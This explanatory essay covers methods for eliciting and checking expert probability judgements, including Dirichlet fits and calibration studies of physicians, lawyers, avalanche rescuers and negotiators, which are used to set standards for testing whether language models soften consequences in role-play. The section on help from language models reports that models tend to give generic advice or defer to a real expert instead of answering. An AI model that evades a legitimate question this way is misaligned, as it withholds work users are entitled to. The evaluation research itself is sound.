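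Dstl's guide recommends asking experts for the most likely value and treating it as the median, so as not to confuse them. Evaluators should avoid this shortcut because the two values can differ. For the broken legs, the most common stay might be 4 days even though half the patients stay longer than 6, and using 4 as the median would make every stay in the final curve too short.

### Chance between cases and doubt about the rate

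The rescue doctor's 11 chips on D stand for companions on the avalanche scale, not for how sure the doctor is. In the usual roulette method, chips do show confidence. The experts in *Dietary reference values for sodium*, for example, placed 20 chips along a scale of numbers to show where a single unknown value might lie, so stacking the chips on fewer numbers showed more confidence than spreading them out. A doctor who puts all 20 chips on D claims that everyone dies, but could still be unsure about that claim.

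Two things are uncertain here. The first is whether the next buried companion will survive, which would remain uncertain even with perfect records of a hundred thousand such burials, because some people happen to have an air pocket and others don't. The second is what those records would show. Our invented doctor says 55% would die, but might not be very surprised if the records showed 45%.

Coins illustrate the difference. If nobody can tell which side a bent coin favours, we may give it the same 50% chance of heads on the next toss as a new coin. Over a thousand tosses, we would expect about 500 heads from the new coin, but the bent one might well give 300 or 700. More tosses will show how often the bent coin lands heads, but the next toss of either coin will still be unpredictable.

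An evaluator needs to know both the chance variation between cases and the expert's uncertainty about the true death rate. The language model should reproduce the chance variation. The uncertainty shows how far the model's death rate can be from 55% before the evaluator should object.

Experts easily confuse the two. Dallow, Best and Montague (2017) used SHELF for more than 30 studies at the drug company GSK, as they report in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*. They asked experts about the true effect of a drug, but the experts often struggled with the idea and let the chance variation of a single trial affect their answers. Asking them to imagine the result of an infinitely large trial helped. Dstl sees the opposite risk in questions like "how many times out of ten?" An expert with no idea may simply say five or eight, and nobody can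 tell from the number alone that it is a guess. Dstl's solution is to ask a second question, about the number itself.

### The Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution can record both kinds of uncertainty in four numbers. The true shares of A, B, C and D must add up to 100%. They could be 15%, 15%, 15% and 55%, for example, or 25% each. The distribution assigns a plausibility to every possible set of shares.

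The four numbers, one for each result, work like a tally of cases. Each number divided by their total gives the expected share of that result. The total, usually written *n*, shows how much evidence the tally represents. If our invented doctor considers their knowledge equivalent to 20 observed cases, the distribution is Dirichlet(3, 3, 3, 11). The plausibility of a list of shares *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* is then proportional to *a*² × *b*² × *c*² × *d*¹⁰, where each exponent is one less than the number in the tally. By this formula, the doctor's own list is about 120 times as plausible as an even split.

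The doubt about any one share follows from its expected value *m* and the total *n*:

standard deviation = √(*m*(1 − *m*) / (*n* + 1))

The standard deviation for deaths is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 21), or about 11 percentage points. The distribution gives a 90% chance that the true death rate lies between 37% and 73%. The standard deviation for each of the three kinds of survival is about 8 points.

The doctor placed 20 chips and has knowledge worth 20 cases, but the match is a coincidence. An evaluator who sets *n* to the number of chips is making up the expert's confidence. If someone whose knowledge was worth only 5 cases had placed the same chips, the expected death rate would still be 55%, but the standard deviation would be about 20 percentage points. With knowledge worth 100 cases, the distribution would be Dirichlet(15, 15, 15, 55) and the standard deviation about 5 points.

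Few people can say how many cases their knowledge is worth. A doctor who has attended 20 burials can't just answer 20, because those burials may have differed from the scenario and the doctor has also read about many others. The facilitator can estimate the number by inventing some evidence and asking how it would change the expert's answer: "Suppose you saw reliable records of another 20 burials exactly like this one, and only 5 of the people had died. What would you say the death rate is now?" Updating a Dirichlet distribution means adding the new cases to the tally, so an expert with knowledge worth 20 cases should now say (11 + 5) out of 40, or 40%, halfway between the old estimate of 55% and the 25% in the new records. An expert who moves only to 50% is treating their knowledge as worth about 100 cases. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) traces work with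 hypothetical samples back to an early comparison by the statistician Robert Winkler, and mentions a newer version in which experts choose among pictures of possible future data.

Another way is to ask for quartiles of each share. *Eliciting a Dirichlet Distribution*, a guide to the SHELF software, uses the example of children in intensive care with severe pneumococcal infections. An expert judged what proportion would survive in good condition, survive with lasting effects, or die:

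| | Good condition | Lasting effects | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 50% | 22% | 11% |
| Median | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Upper quartile | 60% | 35% | 20% |
| Cases the answer is worth | 45 | 21 | 29 |

The last row, which the software calculates from the quartiles, shows that the expert was much surer about good recoveries than about lasting effects. A Dirichlet distribution has only one total, so it cannot match both levels of certainty. The software can use the best compromise, here about 30 cases, or the lowest figure, 21. The guide calls the lowest figure more conservative, and it is the better choice for testing a language model because it does not make the expert seem surer about any result than they said they were.

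The single total could also be a problem in the avalanche scenario, because a rescue doctor might know the death rate well but have little idea how many survivors still limp after six months. The evaluator could ask about deaths first, and then about how the survivors divide among the other outcomes. This is already a sensible precaution against wording effects, and it would also let the evaluator give each answer its own number of cases.

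### Checking the answers

The numbers on the sheet are a first draft. People often don't notice what their answers imply until someone says it back to them, so the facilitator asks the invented doctor, "So 9 in 20 survive?" The doctor may have thought three chips each on A, B and C was modest, and may be surprised that they add up to a survival rate of 45%. If so, the doctor should move some chips.

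The facilitator can restate the expert's doubt in the same way. Dstl advises showing the expert the values that cut off the lowest and highest 5% of the fitted distribution and asking why the truth is unlikely to be so extreme. In this example, the facilitator would ask whether a careful count could plausibly show that only 37% die, or as many as 73%. If the doctor finds 30% believable, the distribution is too narrow because 20 cases is too many.

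Dallow and colleagues saw the need for this feedback when they started with quartiles. Some experts misunderstood the question and gave answers that produced U-shaped distributions, which treat the extremes as more likely than the middle. None of them believed that, and the mistake became clear when they reviewed the curves. Other experts felt obliged to produce a symmetrical bell shape because they had seen so many in statistics courses.

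Asking the opposite question catches other mistakes. Some time after placing the chips, the doctor is asked, "Of 100 such companions, how many are alive after six months?" The answer should be about 45. If it is 60, the two answers add up to 115, and at least one needs rechecking. The medical students in the Redelmeier study gave survival and death rates that added up to almost exactly 100%, so a large mismatch suggests that the doctor has misread something, such as the time horizon. A match is only mildly reassuring, because the doctor may remember the chips and subtract from 100.

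The facilitator should also ask about the better choice, here searching at once with the transceiver. Johnson and colleagues did something similar when they asked specialists about three-year survival among patients with pulmonary hypertension, a lung disease, both with and without medicine. If our invented doctor puts 11 chips on D for the immediate search too, either leaving wasn't a poor choice or the doctor has misunderstood the scenario, perhaps by assuming that the patrol was standing at the edge of the slope. If the doctor puts more chips on D for the search than for leaving, something has almost certainly gone wrong.

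Finally, if the expert puts no chips on an outcome, the facilitator should ask whether it is impossible or just rarer than one in 20. With 20 chips, the smallest share above zero is 5%, so an expert who thinks that one companion in 100 is unharmed has to either exaggerate or leave A empty. An empty A would mean that the companion is never unharmed, and a Dirichlet distribution doesn't allow zeros anyway. If the outcome is just rare, the expert can give a number out of 1,000 instead.

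These checks won't reveal an expert who is consistently wrong, such as one who overestimates every death rate. They also don't catch wishful thinking, which Dallow and colleagues noticed in drug developers who gave the effects they hoped to see. An avalanche instructor might instead overestimate deaths to make the warning stronger. Asking experts for their reasons helps with these biases more than arithmetic does.

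The expert should therefore write down the reasons for the figures. Our invented doctor might note that the skier needs ten minutes to reach the hut, that the patrol needs time to get ready and about as long again to return, and that few people survive so long under the snow without an air pocket. Another expert can then dispute the patrol's speed instead of the 55%. SHELF has a template for recording each step and any conflicts of interest. Even experienced facilitators leave gaps. In the 2014 workshop, O'Hagan questioned a probability that looked too low and heard good reasons for it, but he admits that the record includes neither his question nor the reasons, so a reader will wonder whether the figure is defensible.

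### Which format gives better judgements?

O'Hagan says that nobody can tell which of the leading procedures is best. A proper experiment would need many real experts, randomly assigned to different procedures, and many questions in their own field whose answers later become known. Most existing experiments test only a small part of a session, often on psychology students. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes such evaluations as extremely difficult and costly.

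The comparisons that exist seem to favour chips. Summarizing several of them, *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* reports that the roulette format appears to improve accuracy and reduce overconfidence. It adds that chips, unlike quantile questions, let experts see at once what they have said. In the study of pulmonary hypertension, specialists found 20 chips workable and gave similar answers when asked again, which is evidence of consistency but not accuracy. Dallow and colleagues report, from experience rather than an experiment, that they switched from quartiles to chips because experts found chips more intuitive.

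SHELF's guidance nevertheless recommends quartiles, or thirds, over chips. O'Hagan's reasons are that experts are tempted to build a nice shape with the chips, and that people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they see. He asked people on a course how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics, using ranges such as 100 to 109. One version of the question had a single range for fewer than 60 medals, and the other split that range in two. On average, people gave the single range a probability of 7.7% and the two smaller ranges a combined 10.4%. The sample was small, and O'Hagan says the result proves nothing, but it fits with earlier research.

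In the avalanche example, an even spread over A to D would put only 5 of the 20 chips on death. If this tendency slightly affected our invented doctor, the 11 chips on D might reflect a true belief of 12 or 13, and the standard would be too mild. Asking about deaths first should help here too, since an even split between alive and dead is 10 and 10, which is close to what the doctor thinks. Switching to quartiles wouldn't be an easy solution, because the doctor would have to give them for four shares that add up to 100%.

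Chips or "out of 100" seem sensible for an outcome scale, and quartiles for days and dollars. The choice probably matters less than whether the expert understood the question. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* found that health researchers often justified their format by pilot exercises or by how easy it was for experts. An evaluator could reasonably try both formats on one physician and see which causes less confusion.

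### Help from language models

Experts are scarce and sessions take hours, so several research groups have tried asking language models for the distributions instead. In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024) told models to play a specialist and, in some versions, to follow the SHELF protocol. The researchers had to insist on a fixed answer format because models otherwise tend to give general advice or recommend consulting a real expert.

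*Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) goes further and has the model propose at least two sets of distributions, explain its reasoning and discuss the weaknesses of each. The paper argues that this makes the suggestions more reliable. However, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that although larger models were more accurate, extra reasoning effort did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The models' ranges initially contained the true value far less often than they should have. If a model gave a range of 53% to 57% for the share of companions who die, almost any set of playthroughs would look unrealistic.

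*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes human experts in the field as the most valid source and simulated experts as a possible supplement or replacement. It cites as a promising sign that some models' risk estimates correlate highly with those of human experts or with known answers. But a high correlation doesn't rule out softening. If a model halved every death rate, its figures would still correlate perfectly with the true ones.

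The census exercise suggests that if a model drafted the figures for the doctor to correct, the doctor would stay too close to the draft, so a mild draft would produce a mild standard. A model is more useful before the session, to find reports for the dossier, and after the doctor has written down a private answer. It can then prompt the doctor to recall burials they may have forgotten, such as those where the patrol arrived late or the companion died in hospital a week later.

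## How well physicians, lawyers, survival instructors and negotiators judge consequences

A careful session brings out what an expert believes, but the belief may be wrong. The invented rescue doctor who put 11 of 20 chips on death could defend that figure through every check and still be 20 percentage points off. Detecting such an error requires comparing experts' figures with what happened. Researchers have done this in several professions, though rarely for the exact question used in a test for softening.

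To know what follows a poor choice, an expert must have come across people who made it and found out how things ended for them. The expert also needs some idea of how many others made the same choice without coming to anyone's attention. People can be very good at their jobs without knowing any of this. For example, a surgeon can be skilled at repairing broken legs without knowing how many people fall off ladders without serious injury.

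### Physicians

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, about nine in ten of them doctors. For each of four common situations, respondents estimated how likely the disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the reference answers from published research.

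| Patient | Disease | Median estimate before the test | Evidence | Median estimate after a positive test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker, 35, with fever and a productive cough | Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Woman, 45, no symptoms | Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Woman, 43, atypical chest pain | Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
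| Man, 65, foul-smelling urine but no pain | Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Morgan and colleagues put the overestimation at 2 to 10 times, but for breast cancer before the test it is closer to 20 times. More than half the respondents were still in residency, but training doesn't explain much of the error. Fully trained physicians did better than residents on the heart question (5% vs. 10%) and slightly worse on pneumonia (85% vs. 80%).

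In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (2024), Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues gave an adapted version of the survey to 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who had practised for 17 years on average. These physicians also overestimated the probability of disease in all six scenarios. For a woman without symptoms, their median estimate of the probability of cervical cancer was 5%, while the evidence-based figure was 0.01%.

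The physicians' errors were smallest for COVID-19. Their median estimate was 80% before the test, against a reference answer of 45–56%, and 99% after a positive test, against 95%. Ataç and colleagues credit the up-to-date information that Turkey's health ministry was providing. That is plausible for the 80%, but no one can overestimate 95% by more than five percentage points. After a negative test, the same physicians said 50%, and the reference answer was 0.04%. That reference answer also looks wrong, because a test would have to miss fewer than one infection in a thousand to lower the probability that far. Evaluators who compare experts' estimates with published figures should also check the figures.

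These surveys cover diagnoses rather than consequences, so they are only partly relevant to role-play. They matter when the scenario leaves the diagnosis open, as it does for the man who took an antacid and went to bed. Suppose 40 of 100 such men are having a heart attack but a physician believes 80 are (both figures are invented). The physician's estimate of deaths from heart attacks will be about double the true number, and an evaluator who relies on it might accuse a realistic model of softening the consequences.

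Doctors tend to overestimate how long patients will live. In a study published in 2000, Christakis and Lamont asked doctors who were referring patients to hospices how long each patient would live. Only 20% of the predictions were right, even with a margin of 33% either way, according to *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network*, which summarizes the study. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* reports that for 468 of these estimates, the median prediction was 77 days and the median survival was 24. Most of the 17 studies of this kind in the review found overestimates, but in one from 2005 the median prediction was 25 days and the median survival was 111.

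Broader predictions are easier to get right, but still difficult. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* followed 1,833 people with incurable cancer who had recently been referred to palliative care. Doctors and nurses jointly predicted whether each patient had days, weeks or months to live, and they were right 61.9% of the time. When doctors predicted death within a week, they were right in 77% of cases, but they predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred within a week.

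Physicians overestimate how likely a disease is, and they often overestimate how long a dying patient has left. An evaluator can't correct for both by multiplying every medical estimate by the same factor.

Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (2005). They asked cancer specialists to estimate, for each of 102 newly referred patients with incurable cancer, how long 90%, 50% and 10% of similar patients would live. The estimates were well calibrated. For example, about 10% of the patients died sooner than the specialists had estimated for the worst-off tenth. A test for softening needs essentially this kind of answer. The study is small, and the same specialists weren't also asked for a single prediction, so their experience may explain the good result as much as the wording of the question does. The result at least shows that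 some physicians can state a realistic distribution for patients like the ones they follow.

### When seriousness gets into the probability

Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest a more charitable reading of the Morgan survey, that the doctors may have answered a different question from the one they were asked. Missing a pneumonia can kill the patient, while a needless course of antibiotics usually does less harm. A doctor asked for the probability of pneumonia may therefore give a number closer to the strength of the case for treatment.

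Nixon and colleagues work out how much worse a missed disease would have to seem, compared with unnecessary treatment, for this to explain the answers. If *s* is the stated probability and *t* the true one, their formula amounts to

cost ratio = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*t* / (1 − *t*)]

After a positive mammogram, doctors' median estimate of the chance of cancer was 50%, while the middle of the evidence range is 6%. Expressed as odds, these are 1 and about 0.064. The first is about 16 times the second, so these doctors would have to consider a missed cancer about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. Nixon and colleagues calculate ratios of 16.7 for breast cancer, 15.8 for pneumonia and 21.4 for heart disease. They think doctors could reasonably hold such views, and they derive a similar ratio for pneumonia, 14.7, from an older study of physicians' attitudes.

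The match for pneumonia is interesting, but the argument assumes that the doctors privately knew the right probabilities. Any overestimate, whatever its cause, produces a cost ratio above 1. Morgan and colleagues also asked about an unnamed disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, with a test that catches every case and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and one sick person would test positive, so a positive result means a 2% chance of disease. The median answer was 95% in both Istanbul and the United States. That answer is hard to attribute to fear of missing the disease, because the disease had no name. Some of the overestimation must be error, and one of Morgan's respondents said that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine."

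Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their idea, and recommend that future surveys ask how bad each error would be as well as how likely each outcome is. An evaluator can do this with two questions. For the man with the antacid, the facilitator first explains that nobody will treat a patient on the basis of the answers, and then asks, "Of 100 such men, how many are dead by morning?" Once the physician has written down a number, the facilitator asks on a separate sheet, "How much worse is it to leave a heart attack untreated than to send a healthy man to hospital for the night?" A physician who wants to record that nobody should ever go to bed with these symptoms can then do so in the second answer instead of inflating the death rate.

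Death is already the worst result on the outcome scale, so the expert doesn't have to make it more frequent to show how bad it is.

### Lawyers

Lawyers regularly advise clients on their chances and eventually see the results, so they could learn from practice to predict accurately. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) tested the accuracy of predictions by 481 attorneys in 44 US states. Each attorney chose a real case due for trial within 6 to 12 months, named the minimum result that would count as a win, and estimated the probability of achieving that or better. The researchers called back after the case ended.

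On average, the attorneys gave themselves a 64% chance, and 57% of them succeeded. The most confident were the furthest off. Those who gave less than 46% were too pessimistic, averaging 27% but succeeding in 48% of cases, while those between 46% and 65% were about right. The error also depended on whom they represented:

| Lawyers for | Average stated chance | Achieved their goal |
|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiffs | 65% | 52% |
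| Civil defendants | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defendants | 50% | 44% |

Experienced lawyers were no more accurate. Those with more than ten years in practice estimated their chance of success at 63% on average and succeeded in 55% of cases, while the others estimated 65% and succeeded in 57%. The researchers asked 212 of the lawyers to think of reasons they might fail before giving an estimate. Their average was 64.3%, the same as that of the other 269. Eighteen lawyers declined to give any reasons. Written reasons don't seem to correct the estimate by themselves, but they are still useful because another lawyer can dispute them.

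Lawyers may learn so little from experience partly because they remember their cases as more successful than they were. When the researchers called the lawyers back, without reminding them of their original goals, about 66% said they had achieved those goals, but only 57% had. A lawyer who estimates from memory how often such claims succeed may therefore guess too high.

These lawyers were predicting their own success for a client they had a duty to fight for, so they had more reason to hope than a lawyer judging a role-play about an invented shopper who slipped on a wet floor. Only 31% of the cases went to trial and 59% settled, so the study wasn't mainly a test of predicting verdicts. Many of the 859 lawyers who made predictions also dropped out, mostly because their trials were postponed.

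A lawyer who imagines representing the shopper who turned down $40,000 may well give too optimistic an estimate and set too mild a standard. The facilitator can ask lawyers who usually act for claimants and others who usually act for shops, and tell both groups that they represent nobody. Both must see the same list of results, since Fox and Birke found that a change of wording can shift lawyers' probabilities. It also helps to choose lawyers who handle many cases of the same type. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues mention a Dutch study in which criminal lawyers with more cases per year in their field were better calibrated, though years in practice alone again made no difference.

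### Buried skiers

Avalanche instructors can check their rules against unusually good records. In 1994, the first statistical analysis of Swiss accidents put the chance of survival at more than 90% for the first 15 minutes under the snow. An instructor who learned this would reasonably tell students that they had 15 minutes for a rescue.

People buried by avalanches have less time than the old survival curve suggested. Rauch, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Avalanche Survival Rates in Switzerland, 1981-2020*, analysed 1,643 people whose head and chest had been under the snow. The estimated chance of survival was 91% after 10 minutes, 76% after 15 and 31% after 30. Part of the difference from the old curve comes from missing data. Nobody had recorded the length of burial for 26% of the survivors, compared with 3% of the dead, perhaps because people who pull a friend out alive don't think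 to check the time. When Rauch and colleagues filled in the missing times statistically, the estimated chance of survival after 15 minutes fell to 83% even for the 1980s.

These records can be used to check the invented rescue doctor's estimate that 45 of 100 companions would survive if the skier left to fetch the patrol. Organised rescuers in Switzerland dug out 147 people between 2011 and 2020, and 34 (23%) survived. The death rate was therefore 77%, compared with the doctor's estimate of 55%, and just above the 37% to 73% range the doctor considered plausible. If the doctor accepted these rescues as exact matches for the scenario, the tally of 11 deaths in 20 cases would become 124 in 167, and the expected death rate would rise to 74%.

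The Swiss records don't match the scenario exactly. Half of the people in them had been under the snow for more than 65 minutes when organised rescuers got them out, and a quarter for more than seven hours. In the scenario, the hut is ten minutes away, so a patrol that gets ready in five minutes arrives after about 25. Strapazzon, Thomassen and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergency care for avalanche buried patients* that digging someone out completely from a depth of one metre can take 5 to 20 minutes. The companion will therefore probably be buried for roughly 30 to 45 minutes, plus the time it takes to find them.

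The 23% figure may also be too low because organised rescuers often take over after companions have searched and failed. The people they dig out were buried deeper, at a median of 100 centimetres in the last decade, compared with 68 for companion rescues. Strapazzon and colleagues report that deeper burial lowers survival regardless of how long it lasts. In the scenario, nobody has searched yet, so the victim may still be close to the surface.

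The 30-minute survival estimate of 31% is probably the closer comparison. It suggests that about 70 of 100 companions would die, and perhaps a few more if the digging is slow. The doctor is probably too optimistic by about 15 points, but the records are too imprecise to confirm this, because the estimate's 95% interval runs from 11% to 51%. The facilitator should show the doctor these figures and ask what justifies a higher survival rate.

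An error of this size would affect the test's result. If a language model lets the companion die in 50 of 100 playthroughs, it looks nearly realistic against a standard of 55 deaths but clearly too lenient against a standard of 70.

The records also show that leaving is a poor choice. Of the people dug out by companions between 2011 and 2020, 75% survived. Some of the gap between 75% and 23% exists because companions find the easier cases, so the gap overstates how much the skier's decision to leave lowers the chance of survival.

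The Swiss data can't be used to divide the survivors into A, B and C, because they record only whether people lived. The doctor's medical knowledge is more useful here. Strapazzon and colleagues note, for example, that nobody whose heart had stopped after 20 to 60 minutes under the snow has survived with good brain function. Companions who end up unharmed must therefore come almost entirely from those whose hearts were still beating, but the doctor still has to judge how many that is.

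### Lost people

The records for other kinds of survival are harder to use. Researchers at Oregon Health & Science University reviewed all 4,244 search and rescue missions that began in Oregon between 1997 and 2003 to help rescuers decide when to end a search. They took the 2,302 missions with a known outcome, built a model on those up to 2000, and tested it on the later ones. Time was the best predictor, and 99% of the people found alive were found within 51 hours of being reported missing.

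The 99% is the share of survivors who were found within 51 hours. It doesn't mean that someone lost for longer has a 1% chance of survival, because that chance also depends on how many of the people found later were dead. Suppose searchers find 1,000 people alive, 10 of them after 51 hours. If they also find 10 bodies after 51 hours, half of the late finds are alive. If they find 490 bodies, only 2% are, though the 99% figure is unchanged. The researchers do describe survival after 51 hours as low, but they warn against calling off every search at that point, and they had no data on the missing people's health or outdoor experience.

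An evaluator can learn even less from these figures about what happens to a hiker who leaves the trail without telling anyone, because the figures measure time from when someone reports the hiker missing. If nobody expects the hiker home, that could be days later.

The largest collection of search records, the International Search and Rescue Incident Database (ISRID), has similar problems. It is meant to show where a lost person is likely to be, not how they are likely to fare. A chapter called *Limitations of ISRID Statistics* warns that some of the data is certainly wrong, that the sample is limited and that behaviour may differ between cultures. The statistics also don't account for terrain or local history, such as the spot where hunters in a particular forest always take the wrong turn.

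The chapter is just as critical of people who rely on experience. It describes the most dangerous search planner as one who has seen a situation once or twice and expects the next lost person to behave the same way. Survival instructors' estimates call for the same caution. Wanvig wrote that survivors with a polished lid had a better than 80% chance of rescue on the first day. He may have been right, but neither the Oregon study nor ISRID can confirm it, so it is better to ask him where the number came from and record a wide range.

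### Negotiators

In a negotiation, the consequence of a choice depends on what somebody else decides, and experts are poor at predicting that. *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007), by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices, using eight real conflicts. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that when experts relied on their judgement alone, about one in three of their forecasts was correct, and that expertise didn't appear to affect accuracy. The experts had expected to do better than students.

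Thinking harder about the other side doesn't help much either. In a later experiment, Green and Armstrong asked people to consider what each party would do given its role. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy* reports that 27 postgraduates at a naval school, who counted as experts, were right 31% of the time and 103 students were right 33% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing.

Two methods did better in the thesis. When forecasters listed similar past conflicts and based their forecasts on how those had ended, 45% of the forecasts were correct. When people role-played the parties to the conflict and their decision served as the forecast, 62% were correct.

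The last result is useful for testing role-play with language models. An evaluator who wants to know how managers react when an applicant bluffs about a better offer could ask a negotiation expert, or could have 50 pairs of people play the scene and count the results. The people playing managers should have hired someone before, and they need a reason to care about the salary budget, or they will give in as easily as the model does. Even then, people may be nicer in a role-play than at work.

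It is unclear how far these studies apply to a job offer. Green and Armstrong chose conflicts such as wars and labour disputes, which are rare and differ from one another, while a recruiter may have seen hundreds of applicants ask for more money. Green and Armstrong also counted how often a forecast named the right decision, which doesn't measure how well someone judges the distribution of possible outcomes.

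The results nevertheless make it hard to justify paying for the most eminent negotiator available. *Experts who don't know they don't know*, a published comment, describes them as unsurprising because Armstrong had argued decades earlier that expertise beyond a minimal level doesn't improve accuracy in many fields. An ordinary hiring manager with a good memory, or preferably a file of past offers, may be the better choice.

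### The cases experts never see

Many of these errors could arise because experts learn from the cases that reach them, which are not a random sample.

In 1984, Patricia and Jacob Cohen described what they called the clinician's illusion. Patients who stay ill for a long time make up a large share of a doctor's practice, so the illness looks worse than it is for most people who get it. Suppose ten people a month develop an illness, and nine recover after a month while the tenth stays ill for 100 months. A clinic that treats them all will eventually have about 9 short-term patients and 100 long-term ones on any given day. More than 90% of the patients its doctor sees that day will be chronically ill, although only 10% of the people who develop the illness become chronic cases.

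Emergency physicians have a similar problem. They meet people whose poor choices harmed them, but rarely those who were unharmed. In an invented example, 100 men go to bed with chest pain. Thirty die during the night, 20 come to hospital the next day, and 50 feel better and never tell a doctor. The emergency physician sees only the 20. The physician may overestimate the danger of waiting because the 50 who recovered are missing, or underestimate it because the 30 who died are missing too. Physicians can't tell which error they are making just from knowing that their experience is selective.

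In survival training, the stories come mostly from people who lived. An instructor may hear from someone who walked 20 miles through the snow and reached a town, but not from those who froze trying the same thing, and so may come to think that walking out is a reasonable gamble. A rescuer who recovers the bodies may think it is suicide, and both could be describing their own experience accurately.

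The facilitator can ask about the missing cases directly: "Of 100 men who do this, how many would you ever hear about? What happens to the rest?" Most experts will have to guess at the second question, which is a good reason to widen their range and to find someone who sees the other cases, such as a coroner for the men who died at home or a family doctor for some of those who recovered.

Teachers have an additional reason to exaggerate. An avalanche instructor who tells a class that people who leave a buried friend to fetch help usually lose the friend is trying to save lives, and adding that a quarter or more of the friends survive wouldn't improve the lesson. After twenty years of teaching it that way, the instructor may believe the exaggeration. Searching immediately would be the right advice whether 55% or 95% of the abandoned friends died, so giving that advice is no evidence that the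 instructor knows the death rate.

If an instructor's figures entered the standard unchecked, a realistic model could seem too lenient just because it sometimes let people get away with mistakes. The facilitator should ask instructors, "How often do people make this mistake and come home fine?", because lessons leave those cases out. The facilitator should also explain that students won't see the figures.

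### Which expert for which question

An expert's job title matters less to an evaluator than whether the expert sees how such cases end and whether there are records to check their judgments against.

| Question | Whom to ask | Records to use with them | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to people who ignore a symptom? | An emergency physician, plus a coroner or family doctor | Studies that follow people from the first symptom, and death records | Judging from those who reach hospital |
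| How does a known illness develop? | A specialist who follows such patients for years | Follow-up data on similar patients | Misjudging how long patients live |
| How does a trial end? | Lawyers for both sides with many similar cases | Verdicts and settlements from the same state | Overconfidence, especially on the plaintiff's side |
| Does a buried skier survive? | A mountain rescue doctor | Swiss survival figures by length of burial | Relying on memorable rescues or outdated rules |
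| What happens to a lost hiker? | A search coordinator who also sees the deaths | Local search records, including unsuccessful searches | Generalizing from survivors' stories |
| How does the other party react to a bluff? | People who have often been in that party's position | Files of past offers, or role-plays between people | Too much confidence in a single prediction |

Where good records exist, it makes sense to start from them and ask the expert only how the scenario differs from the recorded cases. In the avalanche example, the writer would start from a 31% chance of survival after half an hour and ask the doctor whether an unsearched slope and a nearby patrol justify a higher number. The doctor knows far more about the effect of those conditions than about the overall death rate.

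There may be no records of how bluffs like the job applicant's turn out. Without records, hiring managers in different industries could give very different answers, and each might be right about their own applicants.

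## When experts disagree

Unlike hiring managers from different industries, experts who disagree about the same buried skier can't all be right. Suppose the evaluator puts the avalanche question to a ski patroller and a mountain guide as well as the rescue doctor. All three experts are invented, and so are their answers, in companions out of 100:

| Expert | A: unharmed | B: full recovery | C: lasting injury | D: death |
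|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patroller | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
| Guide | 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Rescue doctor | 15 | 15 | 15 | 55 |

A language model that has 70 of 100 companions die is too mild by the patroller's figures and too harsh by the doctor's. The evaluator should find out why the two rows differ before averaging them, because if the difference comes from a misunderstanding, averaging won't correct it.

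### Why the numbers differ

The experts may have read the scenario differently. It puts the hut about ten minutes away, but the patroller may picture ten minutes downhill and a half-hour climb back, while the doctor assumes ten minutes each way. In that case they are answering different questions, and the average of their answers isn't a valid answer to either.

They may also have different evidence, for example if the patroller mostly recovers bodies and the doctor mostly treats survivors.

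Experts can also judge severity by different standards. If the companion loses a fingertip to frostbite, one expert may call it a lasting injury and another a full recovery. That difference could move companions between B and C, but it can't explain why the patroller expects 90 deaths and the doctor 55.

Finally, experts may disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, questioned three specialists for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. The specialists also answered ten questions whose answers the researchers knew, six as percentages and four as numbers of people out of 100,000. On those four questions, one specialist's answers were far from the others', possibly because of the change of scale, and the gap narrowed after the three talked. A scoring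 formula that used only the private answers gave this specialist no weight. Without the four questions, the specialist would have had the largest weight of the three, 45%.

Rewriting the scenario can fix a misreading or a vague severity level, and a phone call can catch a mistake in the units, but neither will give the patroller the doctor's experience.

### How much better wording can fix

The best figures on this come from medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbots' answers to health questions met written criteria. Physicians who judged the same case disagreed in 22.5% of cases. For 8,526 of the cases, a separate panel of physicians had labelled what, if anything, made the health question uncertain:

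| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

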